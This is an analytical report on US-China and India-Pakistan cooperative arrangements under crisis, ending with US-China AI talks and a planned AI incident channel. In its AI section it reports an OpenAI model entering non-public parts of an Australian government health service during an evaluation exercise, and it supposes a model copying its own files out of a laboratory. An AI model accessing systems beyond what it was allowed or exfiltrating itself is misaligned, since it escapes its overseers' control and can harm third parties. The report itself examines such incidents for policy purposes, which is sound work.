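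In December 2024, five weeks before the Biden administration left office, the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement for five years on much narrower terms. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that it now covers only basic research and excludes work on "critical and emerging technologies". A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what remained, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The earlier text encouraged cooperation between universities, but the new one covers only work between governments. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (China IPR, 2025), a lawyer's reading of the text, adds that American agencies must clear technological projects within their own government first.

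The United States also won new protections. Each side must try to give the other's researchers prompt entry and exit, and access to relevant places and data. Neither may arbitrarily detain them or bar them from leaving. An annex sets rules for sharing government data, which has been harder to get out of China since a 2021 law on data security.

The US government lists artificial intelligence among its critical and emerging technologies, so the agreement can't support joint work on building AI systems. It is less clear whether the agreement could cover safety research, which often has other uses.

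The agreement is still in force in late 2026, but it has few defenders in Congress. In April the House Oversight Committee (2026) complained that federal agencies had made deals under it that the State Department didn't track, and repeated an official finding that China had commercialised more than 400 patents from joint projects with no benefit to the United States. The department replied that it had a tracking system, though each agency decided which deals to report. In June the committee asked Congress's auditors to investigate.

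Other measures put outside pressure on the same work. In July the Pentagon published a list of 130 foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". According to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), 88 of them are in China, including Fudan University. Congress has discussed barring American institutions from using federal research money to work with certain Chinese partners. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) described scientific collaboration between the two countries as at a historic low.

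Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the eight results of Xi's visit to Washington that September. They include a dialogue on AI, police work against drugs, and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but not epidemics or the science agreement.

### Why a common enemy was enough only once

Smallpox and COVID-19 both threatened everyone. Three differences might explain why the first brought rivals together and the second drove them apart.

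| | Smallpox, 1967–1980 | SARS, from April 2003 | COVID-19, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for the origin | None, since the disease was ancient | China, but nobody in the United States died | China, with over a million American deaths |
| Host | The WHO, which both governments accepted | The WHO, then an American office in Beijing | The WHO, which Washington accused of bias |
| Whose data mattered | Mostly other countries' | China's, after the cover-up had come out | China's, while Beijing was still defending it |
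| Result | Cooperation until the disease was gone | Closer cooperation | Breakdown |

Blame clearly damaged cooperation in 2020, an American election year in which each government wanted the other held responsible. But cooperation grew after SARS, which also began in China and which officials there also hid. Blame over COVID-19 can't explain the American staff cuts or China's withholding of flu strains, because both came before the pandemic. Blame seems to do the most damage when an epidemic kills many people in the country doing the blaming.

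A neutral host helped in both cases. The WHO mission got Americans into China in February 2020 after a direct offer had failed. But the WHO couldn't make China hand over data. Its experts visited Wuhan in early 2021 to study the pandemic's origin and did not receive the raw records they wanted on the earliest patients, and that July China rejected a second study on the WHO's terms. Working through a host also requires both governments to remain members. The United States formally left the WHO in January 2026, as Asia Times' *From charity to connectivity* notes, so the two countries no longer both belong to the body that coordinated the smallpox campaign.

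The risk of embarrassment fits the record best. The smallpox campaign depended on reports from countries such as India and Somalia, and the superpowers could together press those governments to report honestly. When the embarrassing data were Soviet, Moscow behaved much as Beijing later did. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and killed three people. A retired Soviet general later blamed a weapons test on a nearby island. Moscow didn't report the outbreak to the WHO, whose campaign it was supplying with vaccine, and it became public only in 2002.

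SARS also fits, since China opened up once Jiang had exposed the cover-up and there was less left to hide. The flu strains don't fit, because China quickly shared H7N9 data in 2013 but by 2018 was reportedly withholding samples of the same virus, though sharing them would have been no more embarrassing than before. The trade war is a more likely reason than embarrassment, which suggests that a rival may also withhold harmless data simply because the other side needs it.

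The overall state of US-China relations could also explain some of the pattern. Relations were unusually good in 2003, when the United States was preoccupied with terrorism, and three epidemics are too few to separate that influence from the others.

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on has the same difficulty as outbreak reporting, because a government might have to warn its rival before telling its own public. China's handling of outbreaks in 2003 and 2020, and the Soviet Union's handling of the one at Aralsk, suggest that the first warning may come late.

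## What was cut and what was kept in two crises: the United States and China in 2022, India and Pakistan in 2025

The naval rules, the nuclear treaties and the smallpox campaign met their crises at different times, so it is hard to tell whether one outlasted another because of its design or because of luck. Two recent crises allow a fairer comparison, because in each one many arrangements faced the same anger at the same time. In August 2022 China decided within a few days which of its dealings with the United States to stop, and in April 2025 India and Pakistan did the same with each other.

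### China's eight countermeasures

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022. No American politician of that rank had visited Taiwan for 25 years, and Beijing, which claims the island, treated the trip as support for Taiwanese independence. The Chinese military fired missiles into the surrounding waters and held exercises there for days. Beijing also stopped buying Taiwanese citrus fruit and some kinds of fish.

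China penalized Washington differently, by cancelling or suspending eight exchanges. It listed them on 5 August in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022).

| Exchange | Beijing's word | When it came back | What Beijing got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 | Nothing announced |
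| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 | A meeting between the presidents |
| Maritime safety talks | Cancelled | April 2024 | The same meeting |
| Return of illegal migrants | Suspended | June 2024, with a charter flight | Nothing announced |
| Legal help in criminal cases | Suspended | No clear date | – |
| Work against cross-border crime | Suspended | No clear date | – |
| Work against drugs | Suspended | Agreed November 2023, began January 2024 | A Chinese police institute came off a US trade blacklist |
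| Climate talks | Suspended | Agreed November 2022, full talks July 2023 | A meeting between the presidents |

The ministry's wording was a poor guide to how long talks would stay closed. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, translates the three cancelled military items as one phone call and two meetings. On that reading, Beijing had called off particular events and could have scheduled the next ones at any time. But the "cancelled" talks stayed closed for 17 to 25 months, while Beijing agreed to reopen the "suspended" climate talks after about three.

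### What China left alone

Trade in goods between the United States and China reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. The embassies stayed open, the foreign ministers met in New York in September, and Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali in November.

Chinese regulators even signed a new agreement during the quarrel. Under a 2020 US law, about 200 Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges unless American inspectors could examine their auditors' work. Beijing had refused such inspections for more than a decade, saying that audit files might contain state secrets. On 26 August 2022, three weeks after announcing the countermeasures, it agreed to let the inspectors see complete files. An American team then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing them, and in December the US regulator said it had gained full access.

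Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York exchange. Beijing thus kept some of its most sensitive companies away from future inspections before it let the inspectors in. The deal fits Coe and Vaynman's model well, because the benefit to China was large and Beijing reduced what it had to expose.

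The telephone lines between the two militaries also stayed in place but did little good. Chinese commanders reportedly ignored American calls during the exercises around Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart declined.

### The price of each restart

Biden and Xi agreed in Bali to resume climate talks. Neither side announced any American concession in return, apart from the meeting itself. A Chinese balloon then delayed the full talks. When it appeared over Montana, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, so the Americans also used a visit to show anger. The American climate envoy did not reach Beijing until July 2023.

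China's condition for cooperating against drugs was clearer. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, and Chinese companies supplied many of the chemicals that Mexican gangs used to make them. China complained that the United States was in no position to ask for police help while it kept the Chinese police ministry's forensic institute on a trade blacklist. The Commerce Department had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the work when they met in California on 15 November 2023, and the department removed the institute from the list the next day.

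This was a poor precedent for Washington. China had stopped something that the United States badly wanted, then resumed it in exchange for a concession on an unrelated subject. The United States did get real police cooperation in return, and the institute was a small loss, but Beijing learned that suspending such work can win concessions.

The two governments also agreed to resume military talks at the California meeting. Beijing had objected to high-level contacts because Li Shangfu, its defence minister from March 2023, had been under American sanctions since 2018 for buying Russian weapons. Washington refused to lift them. Xi dismissed Li that October for unrelated reasons, which removed the obstacle without either government having to give way.

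The maritime safety talks resumed after 20 months. If every crisis closed a fragile channel for that long, and the channel ran for five years on average between cuts, it would be open only about three-quarters of the time. The earlier calculation, which assumed a one-year gap, was too optimistic.

### The nuclear talks that lasted one round

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending discussions about a second round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department complained that China was refusing to keep arms control separate from other disputes, as Russia had done when it suspended New START.

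Beijing cut only some contacts over those sales. The regional commanders spoke for the first time that September, and the drug and maritime talks continued. Beijing probably chose to suspend the nuclear talks because they offered China so little. Its arsenal was growing quickly but was still far smaller than the American one, and Washington wanted to know how large it would become. Suspending the talks let Beijing protest about Taiwan and avoid that question. Beijing had also proposed little in the first round, so the arms sales may have been partly an excuse.

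Two months after the suspension, China fired an unarmed long-range missile into the Pacific, its first such test there in more than four decades. It told the United States beforehand, though no treaty between them required it, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. Like Russia in 2023, China had stopped talks on its nuclear weapons but still gave notice of a test.

### How the Indus Waters Treaty divides the rivers

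When Britain divided its Indian empire in 1947, the new border cut through one of the world's largest irrigation systems. Some of the gates that fed Pakistan's canals were in India, and in the spring of 1948 the Indian state of East Punjab closed them for several weeks. The World Bank later brought the two governments together, and after nine years of negotiation they signed the Indus Waters Treaty in Karachi on 19 September 1960.

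The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and gives Pakistan the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab in the west. Pakistan's share is about 80 percent of the water, according to *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). India also paid £62 million towards canals to bring western water to Pakistani farms that had depended on the eastern rivers.

Dividing the rivers was simpler than sharing each one, because neither country had to trust the other's measurements every day. But the western rivers flow through Indian-controlled territory before they reach Pakistan, so the treaty needed rules for what India could do there. India may irrigate a limited area and build hydroelectric dams, but the dams may hold back only a little of the water. The treaty caps India's total storage at 3.6 million acre-feet, under 3 percent of what the western rivers carry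 in a year.

Each country appoints an engineer as its commissioner. The two commissioners must meet at least once a year, exchange data on river levels and inspect each other's works. If they can't settle a question, it can go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration.

### Three wars and a slow decline

India and Pakistan fought in 1965, 1971 and 1999, and neither suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. India reportedly kept making its payments under it during the 1965 war.

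The wars are good evidence of the treaty's strength, but it had been weakening for years before 2025. After militants killed Indian soldiers at Uri in 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi reportedly told officials that "blood and water cannot flow together", and the commissioners stopped meeting for some months. They last met in May 2022. In January 2023 India formally asked to renegotiate the treaty. Pakistan was objecting to the design of two Indian dams, Kishanganga and Ratle, and the governments disagreed about whether an expert or a court should decide. By April 2025 the two countries still had a treaty, but most of the regular contact that had kept it working had ended.

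### April and May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next evening India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced five measures (Ministry of External Affairs, *Transcript of Special briefing by MEA*, 2025). India would hold the Indus treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. It closed the main land crossing, at Attari, and cancelled some Pakistanis' visas. It expelled the military advisers from Pakistan's embassy in New Delhi and withdrew its own from Islamabad. Each embassy would shrink from 55 staff to 30.

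Pakistan matched the measures it could. It closed its side of the crossing, expelled India's advisers, stopped all trade and shut its airspace to Indian airlines, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of the weekly press briefing by the spokesperson* (2025). It made an exception for Sikh pilgrims already visiting. It said that any attempt to divert its water would be "an Act of War", and claimed a right to hold every agreement with India in abeyance. When reporters asked whether Pakistan would use that right, the spokesperson said only that all options were open.

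India used terrorism to justify suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, a step it also wanted for other reasons. Its formal letter to Islamabad on 24 April also cited population change and India's push for clean energy, according to Business Today's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2025). These complaints were behind its earlier requests to renegotiate. A crisis gives a government a publicly acceptable reason to drop an agreement it already dislikes.

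India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir early on 7 May, and the two sides fought with aircraft, missiles and drones until 10 May. According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as reported in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

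### Where the treaty stands in 2026

Pakistan asked a court of arbitration in The Hague to rule on whether India could do this. India says the World Bank set up the court in breach of the treaty, and India did not attend the hearing, which ended on 28 April 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026). On 31 August the judges ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force.

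ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out the judges' reasoning. The treaty has no provision for one side to suspend it. Even if Pakistan had sponsored terrorism, that would not breach an agreement about water, and Pakistan had not stopped India from building dams on the western rivers. The judges also did not accept the suspension as a lawful countermeasure, partly because it disabled the treaty's procedure for settling disputes. They ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at the Ratle dam until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on its design. The expert's ruling is due in July 2027 (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*).

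India rejected the award the same day. The court cannot enforce it, so the ruling mostly gives Pakistan a better argument when it asks other governments for support.

India hasn't gained much water either. In September, Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reported that the country could use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs. Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) explains that the suspension has given India more freedom to start projects, but large-scale storage or diversion is still years away. IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026) reported that India was already flushing silt from its Salal dam and defending its plan for a tunnel from the Chenab to the Beas, one of India's own rivers.

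India could immediately stop sharing information, holding meetings and allowing inspections. This is a serious loss for farmers and flood officials downstream, because a dam operator's decision can change the river within a day. But in August 2025, when monsoon rain threatened to flood Pakistani towns, India sent warnings through its embassy in Islamabad instead of the treaty's channel, and described them as humanitarian. India was willing to pass on the same kind of data it had stopped sharing under the treaty, as long as this didn't look like a return to the treaty.

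### The lists of nuclear sites

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. It covers reactors, plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, and stores of radioactive material. The two countries exchange lists of these sites every 1 January so that each knows what to avoid.

India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and facilities again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the fighting. Officials in Islamabad gave Pakistan's list to an Indian diplomat, and officials in New Delhi gave India's list to a Pakistani diplomat, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026). The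 next is due on 1 January 2027.

Under a 2008 agreement, the governments also exchange lists of each other's citizens in their prisons twice a year. They did so in January 2026 and again on 1 July, when Pakistan listed 250 prisoners, according to Geo News' *Pakistan and India exchange lists of prisoners* (2026). Many are fishermen who strayed across an unmarked sea border. Deccan Chronicle's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* reported that Pakistan had sent home 500 Indian fishermen since 2023.

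The nuclear lists require very little of India and Pakistan. Neither government inspects the other's sites, and each reportedly left out a uranium plant when they first exchanged lists in 1992. The lists reveal little that satellites couldn't find, and leaving out a site mainly hurts the country that does so, because the site loses its protection.

Exchanging lists is also easier than obeying the agreement in wartime. In May 2025 rumours spread that India had bombed the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base, where Pakistan is thought to keep nuclear weapons or material. India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, later said that a drone searching for radars might have hit the hills by accident, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency found no radiation leak from any Pakistani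 nuclear facility. The lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement covered that site. Chauhan's denial of a deliberate attack suggests that the Indian military at least wants others to believe it observes the rule.

### The army hotline

India and Pakistan have had a telephone line between their directors of military operations, the generals who run day-to-day operations, since the 1971 war. Staff at the two headquarters normally speak every week. On 29 April 2025, six days after India expelled Pakistan's military advisers, the two sides used the line to discuss shooting across the front line in Kashmir.

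On 7 May, by India's account, its general tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and said that Pakistan would respond. The hotline did not prevent three more days of fighting. On the afternoon of 10 May the Pakistani general called, and the two agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. The firing continued for some hours and then largely ended. They spoke again two days later.

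Washington also pressed both governments to stop fighting, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either of them did. India insists that the two armies settled it directly. Even if American pressure was the main reason they agreed, two armies in contact along hundreds of kilometres still needed a way to set a time to stop. They could use the hotline for this because both generals wanted to talk. The American and Chinese militaries also had phone lines, but in 2022 and 2023 the Chinese side didn't want to talk.

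### Why some arrangements survived

A government might spare an arrangement because the other side values it less, because it takes little effort to keep, because the public doesn't notice it, or because soldiers and technicians run it.

| Arrangement | What happened | Who needed it more | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China work against drugs | Cut in 2022 | United States | Police |
| US-China maritime safety talks | Cut in 2022 | United States | Soldiers |
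| US-China nuclear talks | Cut in 2024 | United States | Diplomats |
| Inspections of Chinese auditors | Begun in 2022 | China | Financial regulators |
| Indus Waters Treaty | Cut in 2025 | Pakistan | Engineers |
| Embassy military advisers, India and Pakistan | Cut in 2025 | Neither | Soldiers |
| Army hotline, India and Pakistan | Kept | Neither | Soldiers |
| Nuclear site lists, India and Pakistan | Kept | Neither | Diplomats |
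| Prisoner lists, India and Pakistan | Kept | Neither | Diplomats |

The last explanation fits these cases poorly. Engineers ran the Indus treaty and officers ran the maritime talks, but governments cut both. India expelled Pakistan's military advisers while Indian generals kept the hotline open. Having soldiers or technicians in charge may still help in quieter times, as it did for the American and Soviet navies, but in a crisis presidents and cabinets can overrule them.

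Secrecy doesn't explain much either, since both foreign ministries announce the exchange of nuclear lists every New Year's Day and newspapers report it. Publicity seems to hurt an arrangement mainly when the public regards it as a favour to the enemy. An opinion article, The Week's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), describes a common Indian view that the 1960 bargain was generous to Pakistan and never brought the stability India hoped for. Modi could present suspending the treaty as the end of a gift. A promise not to attack a neighbour's reactors doesn't look like a gift, because the fallout could drift back across the border.

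Low running costs can't be enough to protect an arrangement, because the maritime safety talks cost a few plane tickets a year and were still cut. It is more useful to look at how much harm cutting an arrangement does, and above all to which side. When Pakistan closed its airspace, Air India estimated that longer routes would cost it about $600 million a year. Pakistan's airports authority lost about 4.1 billion rupees (some $14 million) in roughly the first two months, perhaps a seventh of what the closure cost that one Indian airline over the same period. China cut the drug work knowing that Americans were the ones dying of fentanyl, and India suspended a treaty that protects Pakistan, the country downstream.

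Unequal need is therefore the best predictor of what was cut. Governments cut what their rival needed more, and kept what both needed about equally or what they needed more themselves. The embassy advisers are a minor exception, since neither side needed them more, yet both sent them home. Neither lost much, because the hotline could carry any urgent message between the armies. Even an arrangement that both sides need equally is safe only if it matters to both.

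Knowing who cut an arrangement can bias a judgment about which side needed it more. For the Indus treaty and fentanyl cooperation, the imbalance was obvious beforehand. Climate talks are harder to classify, because the United States and China both suffer from climate change and both wanted credit for acting on it. That may be why Beijing agreed to restore the talks so quickly, but that kind of explanation could be made to fit almost any restoration date.

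The cases are not independent either. China's eight items were one decision by one leadership, so counting them as eight pieces of evidence would exaggerate how much can be learned from the crisis. The crises also differed in severity. Nobody died in the dispute over Pelosi's visit, while India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases, and nobody knows how Beijing would treat its phone lines to Washington in a war. Some exchanges may also have survived because nobody thought to cut them in time.

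Timing also helped the nuclear lists in 2025, because no exchange was due until eight months after the Pahalgam attack. Earlier crises are a better test. In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament, and both countries moved hundreds of thousands of troops to the border. They still exchanged the lists on 1 January 2002, the day India closed its airspace to Pakistani airliners. They also exchanged lists five weeks after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008.

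These lists are balanced, inexpensive, undemanding and decades old, and two crises aren't enough to show which of these advantages helped them survive. The audit agreement helps a little with that question, because it had almost none of them. It was new, it opened files that Beijing had guarded for years, and Chinese officials signed it while publicly punishing Washington. They needed it because about 200 companies would otherwise have lost their American investors.

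## What the two governments have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on the dangers of AI only since 2024, and none of their agreements has been through a crisis like those over Taiwan in 2022 or Kashmir in 2025. So far they have agreed on a few sentences of shared text, held two rounds of talks led by different ministries, and planned a warning channel.

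| Date | Event | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain | Both sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
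| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | New channels for consultation |
| 19–20 September 2026 | Trade talks in the United States | First AI dialogue under the trade talks |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Talk of "minimum guardrails", left undefined |

### From Bletchley to Geneva

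Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park over the objections of some British politicians. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories agreed to study the risks together but accepted no obligations. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

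At a meeting two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI. They also agreed to resume military contacts and joint police work against drugs. The AI talks took place in Geneva the following May. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side.

Both governments called the Geneva meeting constructive, but their accounts emphasized different issues. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China. Beijing said that it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology.

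That August, Chinese officials said a second round would follow at a suitable time, but none took place under Biden. Beijing had suspended the nuclear talks in July over arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not need to suspend the AI talks because the two sides had not scheduled another round.

The two governments cooperated more easily on non-binding resolutions at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology.

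### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments published the statement, which makes it their clearest agreement on AI. The United States had made a similar commitment on its own in 2022, but China had not.

Both countries gave up very little by making the promise. Leaders who control nuclear weapons do not want a machine to decide whether to use them, and Congress wrote a similar policy into American law the following month. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise, but cheating would bring little gain, so the lack of inspection matters much less than it did for biological weapons.

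It also leaves out the more likely danger, that software reading radar and satellite data could wrongly report an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but would base it on the software's mistake. The two leaders said only that armed forces should develop AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration tightened controls on chip sales to China, and Beijing banned exports of several metals to the United States the next day. Beijing did not withdraw the sentence about nuclear weapons, and it would have gained little leverage by taking back a promise that also protects China.

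### The Trump administration and the Beijing summit

The Trump administration did not continue the Geneva talks. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused to. That October, Xi mentioned AI as a possible area of cooperation at a meeting with Trump in South Korea that was mostly about trade.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 brought AI back into the leaders' talks. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI "into a more pragmatic framework" for discussion. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' reactions from Stanford's DigiChina project, describes the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain. The summit also created the trade body that Americans call the Board of Trade, and was the first of four meetings planned between the presidents in 2026.

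Beijing also wanted calm. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that it hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Before the trip, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The two governments also described the new relationship slightly differently. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". China's version was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Chinese officials often treat American technology restrictions as a lack of respect.

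### One dialogue with two names

The trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, met in the United States on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said they held the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At these talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

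After the summit, each government published a paragraph on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
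| Warning system | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the American title does not limit the dialogue to machines cleverer than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's list of results kept the ordinary term for AI throughout.

A larger difference concerns what Trump wanted. Hours before the meeting he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump answered that they should "strengthen cooperation on AI". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning. The warmest words about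 cooperation attributed to Trump that day therefore come from the Chinese government, which had an interest in quoting them.

The shared text commits the two sides only to "exchange views". Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. China's list of results mentions neither subject. Testing may be a subject that Washington wants to discuss but Beijing has not yet accepted.

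### What is known about the incident channel

The channel would let either country promptly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to a summary of Bessent's speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline, and that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

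The United States and China still have much to settle on AI compared with what the United States and the Soviet Union settled on nuclear accidents. In September 1971 the two Cold War rivals promised to warn each other about such accidents and specified the circumstances that called for a warning.

| | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning | An unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on warning systems; some planned missile launches | A "serious" incident, not defined |
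| How the warning travels | The Washington–Moscow hotline, if urgent | A direct channel, with no office named |
| What the sender does next | Tries to make the weapon harmless | Not public |
| What both sides do next | Avoid actions that the other could misread | Not public |

The 1971 agreement relied on an existing line that operators on both sides tested every hour. The AI channel needs a similar routine. A duty officer who has never spoken to their counterpart in the other country will probably ask for instructions before sending anything, and the counterpart may not know whom to alert.

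Defining an incident is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, its operators would have seen a break-in from an American company's computers and could easily have taken it for espionage. Such an incident is the strongest argument for the channel, but the warning would have to arrive before the Chinese drew their own conclusion.

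In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche similarly warned that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond.

The American government could also be slow to learn of an incident, which would delay its use of any channel between the two governments. Private companies build the leading models, and California's frontier AI law, the first of its kind in the United States, gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Since late 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, though a misbehaving model would not always count as one.

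Speed might matter less for incidents that only the sending country knows about, such as a model copying its own files out of a laboratory. But governments would be more tempted to keep quiet about them, as China did with disease outbreaks in 2003 and 2020.

The September text calls it a "bilateral communication channel", which could be much weaker than an alert system. Two officials having each other's telephone numbers would meet that description. The American and Chinese armed forces had telephone lines in 2022 and 2023, but the Chinese side did not answer.

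### Whether the November round took place

The two governments had promised to hold a round of the dialogue in November 2026, but on the 17th they had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI safety but no round of the dialogue and no progress on the channel. By early December neither government had publicly reported holding the round.

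The leaders' conversation may have been meant to count as the exchange. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and wanted "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If this was the promised round, its only result was the phrase "minimum guardrails". Officials may instead have met without announcing it, but both governments had publicised the September talks within days and had little reason to hide the next ones.

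The Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, and the two militaries held talks that month on crisis communications and safety at sea, so a general chill between the two countries can't explain why the AI dialogue was delayed. The dialogue was newer than the military talks, but not newer than the Board of Trade, and neither government had named regular staff for it. That is the most likely reason for the delay, though disagreement over the agenda could have had the same effect. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

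### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best models need many thousands of these chips. The controls also cover the machines used to make the chips, so that China can't easily produce its own. Washington says it wants to keep the technology from helping the Chinese military and to preserve an American lead. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

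The controls have been strict at some times and negotiable at others. The Biden administration tightened them in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, and again after Lima. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 percent. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

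Tighter controls came within about two weeks of three of the meetings in this record, but China attended every meeting that followed. Beijing may have learned to treat the controls as a normal part of the rivalry. It may also be that there was never much AI cooperation to cancel, in which case the record is a weak guide to how a working arrangement would fare.

US export controls on chips still affect how the two governments can cooperate. A Chinese official who reveals that a model is dangerous gives Washington an argument for selling China fewer chips. American officials have little reason to discuss limits on computing power while the controls already limit China's share without a treaty.

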